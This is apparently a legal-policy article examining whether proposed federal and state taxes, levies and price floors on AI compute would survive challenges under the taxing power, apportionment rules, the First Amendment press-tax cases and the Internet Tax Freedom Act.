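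Precedent favours the government. In *United States v. Sanchez* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a tax of $100 an ounce on marijuana transferred to people who had not registered with the tax authorities, while registered buyers paid $1 an ounce. A developer that expected to earn several billion dollars from a model might pay the $1,000 rate and train it anyway. The higher levy probably remains a tax as long as training is legal for anyone who pays and some developers do pay. If the rate ended all training, the levy would raise nothing and the government would lose much of its argument.

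The design of the charge may matter more than its rate. A levy would closely resemble the child labour charge if it applied only to developers who knowingly trained a model without safety tests, took 10% of their yearly profits regardless of the model's size, and let an AI safety agency decide who was liable. That would be true even if a company owed less than $1 million. Among the actual proposals, Casar's rule for downloadable models comes closest to this problem, because liability depends on whether a company uses the model to reduce workforce costs. But cutting jobs with AI is legal, the rate is low, and the rest of his tax applies regardless of the company's intent.

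A different complaint about Wyden's excise is that a tax on gross receipts ignores costs. A company that takes in $100 and makes a profit of $4 loses three quarters of that profit to a 3% tax. The Cato Institute estimates that Wyden's excise could push total taxes on data centres above 100% of profits in some parts of the country. The Supreme Court considered a similar objection in *Pittsburgh v. Alco Parking* (1974), where the owners of commercial car parks said that a 20% tax on gross receipts made many of their sites unprofitable. The Court upheld the tax and declined to decide whether the rate was reasonable.

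### Penalties under the commerce power

Developers might gain little by persuading a court that the $1,000 levy was a penalty. The child labour charge failed because, as the Court then understood the Constitution, Congress had no other power over factory employment. The Court abandoned that view in 1941, and Congress can now use its power over interstate commerce to regulate economic activity that substantially affects trade between the states. Training a large model almost certainly qualifies, because it requires expensive chips and electricity and leads to a product sold nationwide. In *NFIB* a majority of the justices said that the commerce power does not let Congress force people to buy something, but a developer that trains a model is already doing business.

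In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a charge of 19.5% of the value of sales on coal producers who stayed out of a price regulation scheme set up by Congress. The Court accepted that the charge was meant to force producers into the scheme, but held that Congress may use a tax or a penalty to enforce any of its powers. On this reasoning, Congress could cap training runs at 10^26 operations and charge $1 billion to anyone who exceeded the cap.

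The difference between a tax and a penalty would still affect the case. If the levy were a penalty, the Eighth Amendment would forbid an amount grossly out of proportion to the offence, so a developer could argue that a $1 billion bill far exceeded any harm its training run had done. The law would also have to define the forbidden conduct clearly. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court required a jury trial before the securities regulator could collect penalties for fraud, so an AI agency might also be unable to impose some penalties on its own. The government would also lose the benefit of the rule that taxpayers generally have to pay a federal tax before they can challenge it in court. These are reasons for Congress to write a steep levy as a tax per operation, without forbidding any conduct.

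### Choosing whom to tax

Each of these proposals taxes some businesses and spares others. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment under federal law, but courts apply rational-basis review to a tax law's distinctions unless the law burdens a fundamental right or uses a suspect category such as race.

*Armour v. Indianapolis* (2012) shows how much unfairness this test allows. The city built new sewers and charged each of about 180 homeowners $9,278, which they could pay at once or in instalments over up to 30 years. Thirty-eight paid in full. The next year the city changed how it funded sewers and cancelled the remaining instalments, but refused to refund those who had already paid. Some of their neighbours had paid only $309 for the same connection. The Supreme Court ruled for the city by six votes to three, because officials could reasonably want to avoid the cost and trouble of issuing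 refunds. In dissent, Roberts objected that convenience could not justify charging some homeowners thirty times as much as others.

The distinctions in the AI bills look easy to defend by comparison. Congress could tax only runs above 10^26 operations because a few large developers are easier to audit than thousands of small ones. It could exempt universities to encourage research, or charge hyperscalers more because it believes they can afford it. The government does not have to prove that any of these beliefs is correct.

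Even Kelly's unit would probably survive rational-basis review, which allows inexact measures, because a legislator could reasonably think that file sizes are easy to record. The unit is a poor measure of computation, and Leahey considers its definition one of several odd choices in the bill. The charge would follow the size of a file much more closely than the work that went into it. A page of plain text takes up a few kilobytes and a short video many thousands, but a model may carry out a great deal of computation before giving a one-line answer.

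A judge in this kind of case would leave much of the economic criticism of these taxes to Congress, even if it is correct. For example, Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warn that a tax on AI would slow its adoption and might still not raise enough to address the national debt. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that taxing AI would push development abroad (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026).

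### Fixing the price of chips

Congress could also make compute more expensive without a tax, by setting a minimum price for chips. Courts have reviewed price controls about as lightly as taxes since *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). New York had fixed the retail price of milk at nine cents a quart to protect farmers during the Depression. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a loaf of bread for 18 cents, the set price of the milk alone, and the state prosecuted him. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority held that a price control violates due process only if it is arbitrary, discriminatory or clearly irrelevant to a policy that the legislature may pursue.

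Suppose Congress barred anyone from selling a certain AI chip for less than $50,000 when the market price was $30,000. Buyers challenging the law would have to show that no reasonable person could expect it to help. The government would reply that higher prices mean fewer chips and smaller training runs, which is enough under *Nebbia*. New York acted in that case under a state's general power to regulate business, while Congress would rely on its commerce power, as it did when it regulated coal prices.

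A maximum price would face a stronger challenge, from the seller. Utilities that must serve the public can insist on rates that allow a fair return on their investment, because otherwise the state would be taking their property without compensation. A chipmaker could make the same argument against a cap set below its costs, but its claim would be weaker than a utility's as long as it could stop selling. In *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944), the Supreme Court rejected a landlord's similar complaint about wartime rent control, partly because the law did not require anyone to offer a flat for rent.

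A price cap would also make computing cheaper and probably encourage more of it, so a government that wants to slow AI down would choose a minimum price. A minimum price is arguably the safest way in court to raise the cost of compute, since the rules that apply only to taxes do not affect it. But it would raise no public revenue, and much of the money would go to Nvidia.

### Uniformity and apportionment

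The Constitution requires excises to be "uniform throughout the United States", which means the same rule must apply wherever the taxed activity takes place, even if states end up paying very different amounts. A compute levy could therefore collect much of its money in northern Virginia, where companies have built a large share of American data centres, and still be uniform.

Congress can sometimes even name a place in a tax law. In *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an oil tax that exempted certain oil produced in northern Alaska, because Congress had created the exemption to reflect the high cost of drilling there, not to favour Alaska over other states. An exemption for data centres in very cold regions, which need less energy for cooling, might be upheld for a similar reason, but one meant to reward a committee chair's home state would not.

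A bill from Senator Bernie Moreno would tax large AI data centres on the full value of any incentives that state or local governments give them, so two identical data centres could owe very different amounts in Ohio and Texas. The tax could still count as uniform under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Florida v. Mellon* (1927). Florida, which had no inheritance tax, complained that its residents could not benefit from a federal estate tax credit for inheritance taxes paid to a state. The Court held that the estate tax was uniform because the federal rule was the same everywhere and only the state laws differed.

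The other limit is more serious. Congress must apportion a "direct" tax among the states by population, which makes most such taxes unworkable because rates can differ widely between states. Suppose Congress wants $10 billion a year from a direct tax on AI chips worth $1 trillion. Chip owners in a state with 10% of the population but only 1% of the chips would owe $1 billion on chips worth $10 billion, or 10% of their value every year. Owners in a state with 2.5% of the population and 25% of the chips would owe $250 million on chips worth $250 billion, or 0.1%.

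A yearly federal tax on owning chips might well be a direct tax. In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust* (1895), the Supreme Court treated taxes on personal property, meaning possessions other than land and buildings, as direct taxes. The Sixteenth Amendment later freed income taxes from apportionment, but a tax on the value of a company's chips is not an income tax. The government's best answer is *Hylton v. United States* (1796), in which the Court upheld a yearly federal tax on carriages without apportionment. A chip, like a carriage, is equipment that its owner keeps for use. The three justices who wrote opinions in *Hylton* worried that apportionment would produce absurdly different rates from state to state, much like those in the chip example.

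The Court considered these rules in *Moore v. United States* (2024). The Moores, a married couple, owned shares in an Indian company and owed $14,729 in US tax on their part of its profits, although it had never paid them a dividend. They argued that this was a tax on their shares, so Congress had to apportion it. The Court ruled against them by seven votes to two, because the company had earned income and Congress could treat a share of it as the Moores'. The majority described direct taxes as taxes on persons or property, but expressly left open whether Congress could tax holdings, wealth or unrealised gains without apportionment. Four justices wrote that a gain must be realised before it counts as income under the Constitution, which suggests that they would not read the exception for income taxes broadly. The opinions do not settle how much of *Hylton* still applies to a tax on equipment.

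Congress can avoid the question of whether a compute levy is a direct tax by taxing use. In *Bromley v. McCaughn* (1929), a case about the federal gift tax, the Supreme Court said that a tax on one particular use of property is an excise, even though a tax on owning the same property may be direct. The federal government already charges a yearly tax on the use of heavy trucks on public highways. A charge per operation, or per hour that a chip runs, would also be a tax on use, but a flat yearly fee owed even for chips left in a warehouse would not, whatever Congress calls it.

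The proposals from Casar, Kelly, Wyden and Salinas avoid taxing ownership because they apply to tokens, revenue, profits, generated data or electricity. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is more open to challenge as a tax on ownership. It describes its charge as an excise on "systemically important AI activity", but companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay once, in shares, and the government would end up owning half of each company. Sanders described it as a tax on the companies' stock rather than their profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. The government could defend it as a tax on doing business, citing *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), which upheld a federal excise on corporations. But that excise was 1% of a company's income above $5,000, and a court that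 looked at how Sanders's charge works could easily treat it as a tax on property.

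## The case that charging for computing burdens speech

An opponent who wants a court to review a compute levy more closely than an ordinary tax has to show that the levy burdens speech. The best support for that argument comes from four Supreme Court cases in which newspapers, a magazine and cable television companies challenged state taxes under the First Amendment. The states lost the first three and won the fourth.

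### The press-tax cases

In 1934 Louisiana put a 2% tax on the advertising receipts of publications that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The tax applied to thirteen newspapers, belonging to nine publishers. Four other dailies with slightly smaller circulations and 120 weeklies paid nothing. All but one of the taxed papers had opposed Senator Huey Long, and he and the governor had sent legislators a circular calling the measure "a tax on lying".

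The Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's tax in *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936). Justice Sutherland compared it to the duties the British Parliament imposed on newspapers from 1712, which critics called "taxes on knowledge" because they kept cheap papers, and criticism of the government, from ordinary readers. He found it suspicious that the tax depended on a paper's circulation and not on how much advertising it carried. He added that newspapers still had to pay ordinary taxes. His opinion did not mention the circular, and it left unclear whether the tax was invalid because of its design or because of the politicians' motives.

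Minnesota's tax had no such history. The state exempted newspapers from its general sales tax, but in 1971 it began charging 4% on the paper and ink they used. In 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink that a publication used each year. Only 11 publishers, producing 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers, owed the tax that year. The state collected $893,355 from them, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid $608,634 of it, or about 68%.

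The company sued for a refund, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Minneapolis Star* (1983). The Court found no sign, apart from the structure of the tax, that legislators had meant to censor anyone, but held that the company did not need to prove such a motive. It objected that Minnesota had singled out the press, since no other business paid this tax on the components of goods it would later sell at retail. When a government taxes everyone alike, everyone has a reason to resist an increase. A special tax on newspapers lacks that safeguard, and the threat of a higher rate can discourage criticism of officials. Minnesota said that it needed the revenue, but the Court answered that the state could have taxed businesses generally. The Court also objected to the $100,000 exemption, because it left so few papers paying that the tax resembled a penalty on the largest.

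Minnesota argued that the tax favoured newspapers. Justice Rehnquist, the only justice who would have upheld the tax, calculated that the company would have paid about three times as much under the ordinary sales tax. The majority replied that judges are poor at comparing the burdens of different taxes, and that a legislature allowed to tax the press differently could later tax it more harshly. An AI developer relying on this case would therefore not have to prove that a compute levy cost it more than an ordinary tax would.

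Arkansas had a 4% general sales tax with exemptions for newspapers and for religious, professional, trade and sports magazines. The *Arkansas Times*, a general-interest monthly, paid $15,838.22 and sought a refund. By the state's account, only three magazines in Arkansas paid the tax. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and ruled for the magazine by seven votes to two. Whether a magazine owed tax depended on its subject matter, so officials had to examine its articles to decide. Arkansas said the exemptions helped struggling publishers, but they covered highly profitable sports magazines and excluded struggling general-interest ones. In dissent, Justice Scalia argued that an exemption is a subsidy, and that a state does not restrict speech by declining to subsidise it.

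Arkansas won the next case, *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991). In 1987 it had extended the same sales tax to cable television while continuing to exempt newspapers and magazine subscriptions. The Court agreed that cable companies are speakers and, in much of their work, part of the press, but upheld the tax by seven votes to two. The tax covered nearly all goods and a long list of services, from electricity to hotel rooms, and about 100 cable systems carrying a wide variety of programmes paid it. The Court held that a state may tax some speakers more than others unless the tax is directed at particular ideas or threatens to suppress them.

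*Leathers* identifies three features that make a tax suspect:

- It singles out the press.
- It falls on a small group of speakers.
- It depends on the content of what the taxpayer says.

The Court did not say how many taxpayers make a small group. Justice Marshall, who had written the *Arkansas Writers' Project* opinion, complained in dissent that the majority had not explained which media were entitled to equal treatment. The cases show only that 13 newspapers are a small group and 100 cable systems are not.

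In *Murdock v. Pennsylvania* (1943), the Court struck down a town's flat licence tax, which started at $1.50 a day, as applied to Jehovah's Witnesses who sold religious literature door to door. *Minneapolis Star* describes such taxes as a form of prior restraint, because people had to pay before they could speak and the amount was unrelated to their income. A flat annual fee for permission to offer a chatbot would be open to the same objection, while a charge that rises with use would be easier to defend.

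### Compute as the ink of AI

To apply these cases to AI, a developer first has to persuade a court that a model's output is speech that someone has a right to make or receive. Some advocates argue that it is, including TechFreedom in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), but courts have not settled the question. The developer would then compare compute to a newspaper's paper and ink. These are not speech either, but a publisher cannot print without them, and the Court treated Minnesota's tax on them as a tax on the press.

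The comparison works best for a tax on tokens. Each additional word of an answer requires more computation and adds to the bill, just as each additional page required more ink. At $1 per million tokens, the tax on a novel-length text of roughly 100,000 tokens would be ten cents. The Court was concerned about the power to impose a special tax at all, and did not ask whether Minnesota's 4% tax was heavy enough to close a newspaper. That reasoning would count against the government's reply that ten cents is trivial.

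The comparison is weaker for training, which produces a model's weights. No reader sees any text until someone uses the finished model, so training is more like building a printing press than buying ink. A tax on training can still reduce speech, because a developer that cannot afford to train a model has no model to offer the public. However, a court could reasonably treat training as an industrial process and apply rational-basis review, particularly if the tax also covered models that predict the weather or protein shapes.

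A developer would also have trouble claiming to be the press. The Court gives newspapers special protection against selective taxes partly because they report on the government, and the maker of a coding assistant does not. Not being the press matters less for the second feature, because *Leathers* refers to a small group of "speakers", which could include a company whose models write for the public.

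The developer's case most closely resembles the Minnesota newspaper case if the tax exempts small users. A tax that used the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, for example, would fall only on the companies that train the largest models, much as the $100,000 exemption confined Minnesota's tax to the largest papers. Minnesota defended its exemption as fair, arguing that large publications impose more costs on society and can more easily afford to pay. The Court doubted this because the state gave no similar relief to small businesses in other industries.

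Congress could offer a better explanation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes thresholds as a way to cover potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. *Minneapolis Star* allows special treatment if some special characteristic of the taxpayer justifies it, and the government could argue that danger is such a characteristic. But the paper also warns that training compute is an imprecise measure of risk, and recommends using thresholds to select systems for further scrutiny. A developer could quote this against a tax that applied automatically to every training run above the threshold.

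To show that a steep levy is a tax and not a penalty, the government relies on the money it raises. If a court applies the press-tax cases, revenue alone does not justify the levy, because Congress could raise the same sum by taxing businesses generally. The government would also need a reason to charge these companies in particular, such as safety or the cost of job losses.

### Three possible taxes

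The design of a levy affects which precedent a court is likely to follow. The three taxes below are invented.

| Tax | Who pays | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| 4% on every bill for cloud services, meaning computing that customers rent over the internet | Banks, hospitals, newspapers, AI companies and anyone else who rents computing | *Leathers* (upheld) |
| $1 per 10^20 operations in a training run, with the first 10^26 operations exempt | A few large AI developers | *Minneapolis Star* (struck down) |
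| 1% of a chatbot company's revenue, except revenue from educational use | Chatbot companies, depending on what people use the chatbot for | *Arkansas Writers' Project* (struck down) |

Courts would almost certainly apply rational-basis review to the cloud tax. AI companies might pay a large share of it, but banks and retailers would also be paying it and could be counted on to oppose any increase. Exemptions for a few other industries would probably not change the standard of review. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Court let Congress apply federal wage law to newspapers even though the law exempted some workers, such as seamen and farm labourers. The Court later explained in *Minneapolis Star* that those were isolated exceptions, whereas Minnesota had exempted everyone except the press. Senator Wyden's proposed excise on data centre services looks more like the cloud tax than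 Minnesota's tax, if it covers ordinary business computing as well as AI.

The training tax is much more exposed to challenge. Suppose ten developers exceed the exemption in a year and together perform 3 × 10^27 taxable operations, with the largest performing 2 × 10^27. The tax raises $30 million, and the largest developer pays $20 million of it. That two-thirds share is almost the same as the Star and Tribune Company's, and there are nearly as many taxpayers as the 11 publishers in Minnesota. If the court regards training as an activity of speakers, the government can expect heightened review.

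Congress could make this tax easier to defend by removing the exemption, which would be odd because thousands of businesses and universities that pose no danger would then have to pay. Basing the exemption on a general policy towards small businesses would do less damage. In *Mabee v. White Plains Publishing* (1946), the Court upheld an exemption from wage law for small local newspapers because Congress wanted to treat them like other small-town businesses. An exemption based on a company's total revenue, and matched by a similar rule in other taxes, would fit that case better than one based on the size of a training run.

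The chatbot tax is the hardest to defend. If one customer uses a chatbot to study chemistry and another uses it to argue about politics, the company pays tax only on what the second customer spends. Officials would have to decide which conversations were educational, much as officials in Arkansas had to decide which magazines were about sport. The Supreme Court explained in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a case about roadside signs, that a rule is not content-based merely because officials must read a message to apply it. But this exemption depends on the subject of the conversation, so a court that treated the chatbot's output as speech would probably apply strict scrutiny.

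The legislature could avoid most of the problem by exempting accredited schools, whatever their students ask. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Court allowed Congress to give a tax deduction to donors to veterans' groups but not to donors to other lobbying groups. It reasoned that the difference did not depend on what the groups said. The exclusion for research and nonprofit uses in Representative Casar's bill would likewise be safer if it depended on who the user was than if officials had to judge the subject of the research.

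A company that wins such a case might still have to pay the tax. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political groups challenged a ban on automated calls to mobile phones because it exempted calls collecting government debts. The Court struck down the exemption and left the ban in place. A court could likewise remove the exemption for educational use and leave the company paying tax on all its revenue.

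### The government's replies

The government's simplest reply is that compute is general-purpose equipment. The ink that Minnesota taxed went into publications, while chips that generate text can also detect card fraud or test designs for new drugs. A tax on electricity also makes newspapers more expensive to print, but few people would say it violates the freedom of the press. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, an opinion article, gives the example of a driverless car, whose computations in traffic are purely functional. This reply should be enough to defend a tax on all chips or all cloud services. It is a much weaker defense of a tax on tokens, because Congress would be singling out the one use of compute that consists largely of producing text.

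A second reply is that the burden on speech is incidental. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), officials in New York State wanted to close an adult bookshop for a year because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the First Amendment did not apply, even though the closure would stop the owner from selling books there. The law was aimed at prostitution, which has nothing to do with selling books. The Court reasoned that if every effect on speech counted, a thief could object that prison kept him from speaking in public. The government would say that a compute levy also applies to arithmetic and electricity, whatever the customer is trying to say.

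But in *Arcara* the Supreme Court also recognised that some laws regulate non-expressive activity and still fall disproportionately on speakers, and it gave *Minneapolis Star* as an example. The decision therefore protects a general levy on computing much better than a levy on a few AI developers.

The government could ask for intermediate scrutiny of the narrower levy under *United States v. O'Brien*, the draft-card case. Slowing dangerous training would probably qualify as an important interest, and a tax leaves developers freer than a ban does. But the government would need evidence that some rate reduces the danger without holding back far more speech than necessary. In the earlier example, the $1 rate added only 1% to the cost of a run, so it would probably prevent very little training and do little for safety. The $1,000 rate would prevent a great deal of training, including the training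 of models that would never have harmed anyone.

Scientific American's article describes the same disagreement over a legal limit on model size. Supporters could call any effect on artists and writers incidental. Opponents could reply that a major use of generative AI is producing writing, images and music, so limiting the computing behind it would restrict a large amount of expression. The disagreement also applies to a tax, but less strongly, because people who can afford the tax may keep using the computing.

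### What *Sorrell* adds

The developer's best answer comes from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies sold records of each doctor's prescriptions to data companies, which supplied them to drug manufacturers. The manufacturers' sales staff used the records to decide how to approach each doctor. Vermont prohibited pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. Researchers and others could still obtain them.

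The Supreme Court rejected Vermont's argument that it was regulating a commodity and struck down the law, six to three. Justice Kennedy wrote that even if the records were only a commodity, the law resembled one that stopped trade magazines from buying ink, citing *Minneapolis Star*. He also wrote that the difference between banning speech and burdening it is a matter of degree, and that a burden based on content must pass the same test as a ban. A government therefore cannot defend a charge on chatbots merely by saying that compute is an input or that the charge only raises the price.

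*Sorrell* still leaves room for most compute levies. Vermont had disfavoured drug manufacturers as speakers and marketing as a kind of message. A tax that charges the same rate per operation for every purpose doesn't single out any speaker or message. Kennedy also accepted that ordinary regulation of commerce may burden speech incidentally. He saw a strong argument that the records were themselves speech because they contained information, whereas an hour of chip time conveys no information. The case would help a developer most against something like the chatbot tax, or against a levy that charged AI companies for chips that other industries could use tax-free.

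The government can draw a broader answer from Justice Breyer's dissent, in which he warned that close review of ordinary economic rules would return courts to the early twentieth century, when judges often struck down business regulation they thought unwise. Almost every industry now uses information and software, so a broad reading of *Sorrell* could turn many tax disputes into speech cases.

### Security as a justification

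A levy may survive even if it burdens speech. In 2024 Congress passed a law barring American companies from distributing or hosting the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. TikTok and some of its users sued. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and unanimously upheld the law.

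The statute named TikTok, so it singled out one platform even more clearly than Minnesota had singled out its largest newspapers. The Court accepted this because TikTok collected personal data from about 170 million Americans and the Chinese government could require ByteDance to hand the data over. The justices gave substantial weight to the US government's judgement about a future threat and did not require it to show that China had already obtained the data this way.

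A government defending the training tax would similarly argue that the few developers above the threshold build the models most likely to help with cyberattacks or weapons, and that Congress may act before a disaster happens. But the TikTok ruling, which the Court described as narrow, depended on foreign control, and most American developers are not under foreign control. The government's interest in protecting data was also unrelated to what people said in their videos. The ruling is therefore a closer comparison for a model that can break into a network than for one that can explain how to make a pathogen.

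The government could not use national security to justify a tax meant to pay for retraining workers. It might instead argue that AI companies should pay for the job losses they cause. That is a reasonable principle of taxation, but it resembles Minnesota's claim that large newspapers impose greater social costs. The government would need much better evidence than Minnesota had, and would have to explain why it did not tax other businesses that replace workers with machines.

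The Court also said in *TikTok* that it had never set out a clear framework for deciding when a rule on non-expressive activity receives heightened review because it burdens speakers disproportionately, and it did not create one in that case. A judge reviewing a compute levy could therefore compare it with *Arcara* and the press-tax cases, but would have no settled test for how disproportionate the burden must be.

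### Who has made the argument

No court appears to have applied the press-tax cases to a charge on compute. Commentators on computing and free speech have concentrated on other measures. The Scientific American article considers a limit on the size of models and does not discuss taxes. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, concludes that the government may generally require cloud companies to report objective figures about their customers, such as how much processing power a customer used, but that an order to build tools for decrypting customers' data would compel speech. A tax on operations would need only the objective figures, so her analysis suggests that a levy's reporting requirement could be upheld even if the charge itself were open to challenge.

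The closest current dispute is over Chicago's social media tax, which applies to businesses that gather data on more than 100,000 Chicago consumers in a year. They owe $0.50 for each consumer above 100,000 in a month, according to TaxProf Blog's *First Legal Challenge to Chicago's Social Media Tax* (2026). A platform with 1.1 million Chicago users would owe $500,000 a month. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued the city in an Illinois court in March 2026. NetChoice compares the threshold to Minnesota's $100,000 exemption. Its complaint, quoted in Capitol Fax's *Big Tech sues over Chicago social media tax* (2026), also cites *Arkansas Writers' Project* on the danger of taxing selected media.

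The complaint makes a second argument that matters for AI. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago's Social Media Tax* reports that the tax excludes websites for news, education and public safety, and that NetChoice calls these exclusions content-based. Tech Policy Press' *Chicago's Amusement Tax Asks Big Tech to Start Paying Its Fair Share* argues that the tax is content-neutral and that *Leathers* has already defeated NetChoice's claim. That assumes the point in dispute, because a tax that exempts websites because of their subject matter may not be content-neutral. *Leathers* also kept the rule against taxes on a small group of speakers, so the city would still have to show that enough platforms pay.

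Opponents of other technology taxes, including Maryland's tax on digital advertising, have made similar claims. The Freedom Foundation of Minnesota cites *Minneapolis Star* against Governor Tim Walz's proposal for a per-user tax on large social media platforms. These taxes are easier to connect to speech than a compute levy because they apply directly to companies that distribute what people write and post. A ruling against Chicago's threshold would therefore not settle whether Congress could tax large training runs, but one against the city's exclusion of educational websites would apply more directly to AI, since a chatbot tax that exempted educational use would make almost the same distinction.

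## State levies on computing and state right-to-compute laws

States and cities can tax some things that Congress cannot easily tax. The apportionment rule for direct taxes binds only Congress, so a state may charge a yearly property tax on the chips in a data centre, as many states already do on other business equipment. The First Amendment limits Congress and the states in the same way, but states also face limits that Congress does not. They may not tax more than their share of business that crosses state lines, and a federal statute forbids them to single out internet commerce for taxation. In August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court relied on both of these limits when it ruled against the state's tax on digital advertising.

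### Levies already in force

Chicago taxes the rental of cars, machinery and other goods, and it treats cloud computing as the rental of a provider's computer. The city raised the rate from 11% to 15% in January 2026. Customers owe the tax, and providers usually collect it. A bank or an AI company that rents $1 million of computing for its Chicago office pays $150,000 in tax. This broad tax resembles the one Arkansas successfully defended in *Leathers*.

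Chicago can tax only what people use in the city. In *Hertz v. Chicago* (2017), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the city could not make suburban car-rental offices collect the tax from Chicago residents by assuming they would drive mainly in Chicago. An AI company with a small Chicago office and most of its engineers in California could cite this ruling if the city tried to tax all the computing the company rents.

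Washington State's levy applies to far fewer companies. It covers businesses that do "advanced computing" work, such as developing software or selling cloud services, and belong to a corporate group with worldwide revenue above $25 billion. Since January 2026 they have paid a surcharge of 7.5% of their service income in the state, up from 1.22%, on top of the ordinary business tax. No group owes more than $75 million a year in surcharge, an amount it reaches at $1 billion of taxable income. Above that level, the surcharge gives companies no reason to use less compute.

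A state can also make compute more expensive by ending a tax break. Ramzanali lists sales-tax exemptions and property-tax reductions among the policies that have helped fund the AI boom. In a state with a 6% sales tax, an exemption on $10 billion of servers is worth $600 million. Minnesota ended its exemption for data centres' electricity in 2025 but kept the one for their equipment. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend new exemptions, but the governor vetoed the bill. Voters have since become more hostile to data centres. Akin cites a count in which they voted to limit development in 52 of the 53 local measures decided by mid-November 2026, although these measures concerned construction rather than tax.

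Ending a sales tax exemption is probably the safest of these measures in court, because data centres would then pay the same tax as other buyers. A company's best objection would be that the state had promised the exemption in a contract, since the Constitution limits a state's power to break its own agreements.

### Taxes on business between states

The Supreme Court has long held that Congress's power over interstate commerce also limits what states may do to that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. In *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), it set four conditions for a state tax on interstate business:

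- The taxed activity has a substantial connection with the state.
- The state taxes only its fair share of an activity that spans several states.
- The tax does not discriminate against interstate commerce.
- The tax is fairly related to the services the state provides.

A cloud or AI company will usually meet the first condition by selling to customers in the state. It does not need an office or server there, because the Supreme Court dropped the physical presence requirement in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018).

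To apply the second condition, judges first imagine that every state has passed the same tax. Suppose a state charges 5% on rented computing whenever either the customer or the data centre is in the state. If every state did this, a customer who rented from a local data centre would pay 5%, while one who rented across a state line would pay 5% to each of two states, or 10%. The tax would fail because it favours local deals. The state could fix it by giving credit for tax paid elsewhere, or by taxing only according to the customer's location. Judges also ask whether the state is taxing value that companies create elsewhere, which became the main problem in Maryland.

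A state may tax an activity even if outsiders bear most of the cost. In *Commonwealth Edison v. Montana* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a tax of up to 30% on coal mined in Montana, although about 90% of it went to other states. The rate was the same wherever the coal went. The Court also declined to compare the tax with what the state spent on services for the mines, which left the fourth condition fairly weak. Virginia could rely on this case to defend a tax on each operation performed in its data centres, even though most of the customers are elsewhere.

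### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016. The act prohibits state and local taxes on internet access and discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is discriminatory if the state does not generally impose it on offline transactions in similar goods, services or information. Electronic commerce covers almost anything a company sells, leases or licenses over the internet.

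Cloud rentals and tokens easily fit that definition. A training run on a developer's own chips probably does not, because the developer sells nothing over the internet during training. A state tax on training would therefore be safer under this statute than a tax on tokens, but it would be easier to avoid, because a developer can move a training run to a data centre in another state. Moving servers would not avoid a token tax based on where customers live.

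A dispute over a token tax would be about which products count as similar. Arizona taxed payroll software used online but not manual payroll work. In *ADP v. Arizona Department of Revenue* (2023), a state appeals court upheld the tax, reasoning that automation, not the internet, had changed the product. A state that taxed a chatbot's legal advice but not a lawyer's could make the same argument. Its case would be much weaker if it taxed a model used online but exempted the same model running on a customer's own machines, because the main difference would then be the internet.

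Chicago has won one case under the statute, *Labell v. Chicago* (2019), in which an Illinois appeals court allowed the city to extend its amusement tax to streaming services. Live performances and jukeboxes had exemptions, but the court found streaming closer to the amusements that the city already taxed. The city could defend its cloud tax similarly, because it also taxes people who rent physical equipment.

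### Maryland's tax on digital advertising

In 2021, Maryland became the first state to tax digital advertising revenue, when its legislature overrode the governor's veto. The tax applies to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue and at least $1 million from digital advertising in Maryland. News organisations and broadcasters are exempt. State analysts expected the tax to raise up to $250 million a year for schools, according to Conduit Street's *Fourth Circuit Strikes Down “Pass-Through” Ban in Maryland’s Digital Ad Tax* (2025).

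Maryland taxes only revenue from within the state, but the rate depends on the company's worldwide revenue. The Fourth Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Lierman* (2024) sets out the four rates. The last column shows the tax owed at each rate on $10 million of taxable revenue.

| Worldwide revenue | Rate | Tax on $10 million of Maryland revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.5% | $250,000 |
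| $1 billion to $5 billion | 5% | $500,000 |
| $5 billion to $15 billion | 7.5% | $750,000 |
| Over $15 billion | 10% | $1,000,000 |

Business groups sued in federal court before Maryland's digital ad tax took effect, but the Tax Injunction Act keeps most challenges to state taxes out of federal court. Comcast and Verizon sued in a Maryland court instead and won in 2022. AppleMagazine's *Maryland Supreme Court Reverses Ruling on Digital Ad Tax* reports that the state's highest court reversed that decision the next year because the companies should have gone to the state's tax court first. Neither lawsuit settled whether the tax was valid.

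**The ban on itemising the tax.** One part of the federal case survived. Local businesses had feared that advertising companies would raise their prices, so the legislature forbade companies to pass on the tax "by means of a separate fee, surcharge, or line-item". The state conceded that a company could still add the exact amount of the tax to its price. It could also enclose a cover sheet complaining about the tax, as long as the bill did not list it as a separate charge.

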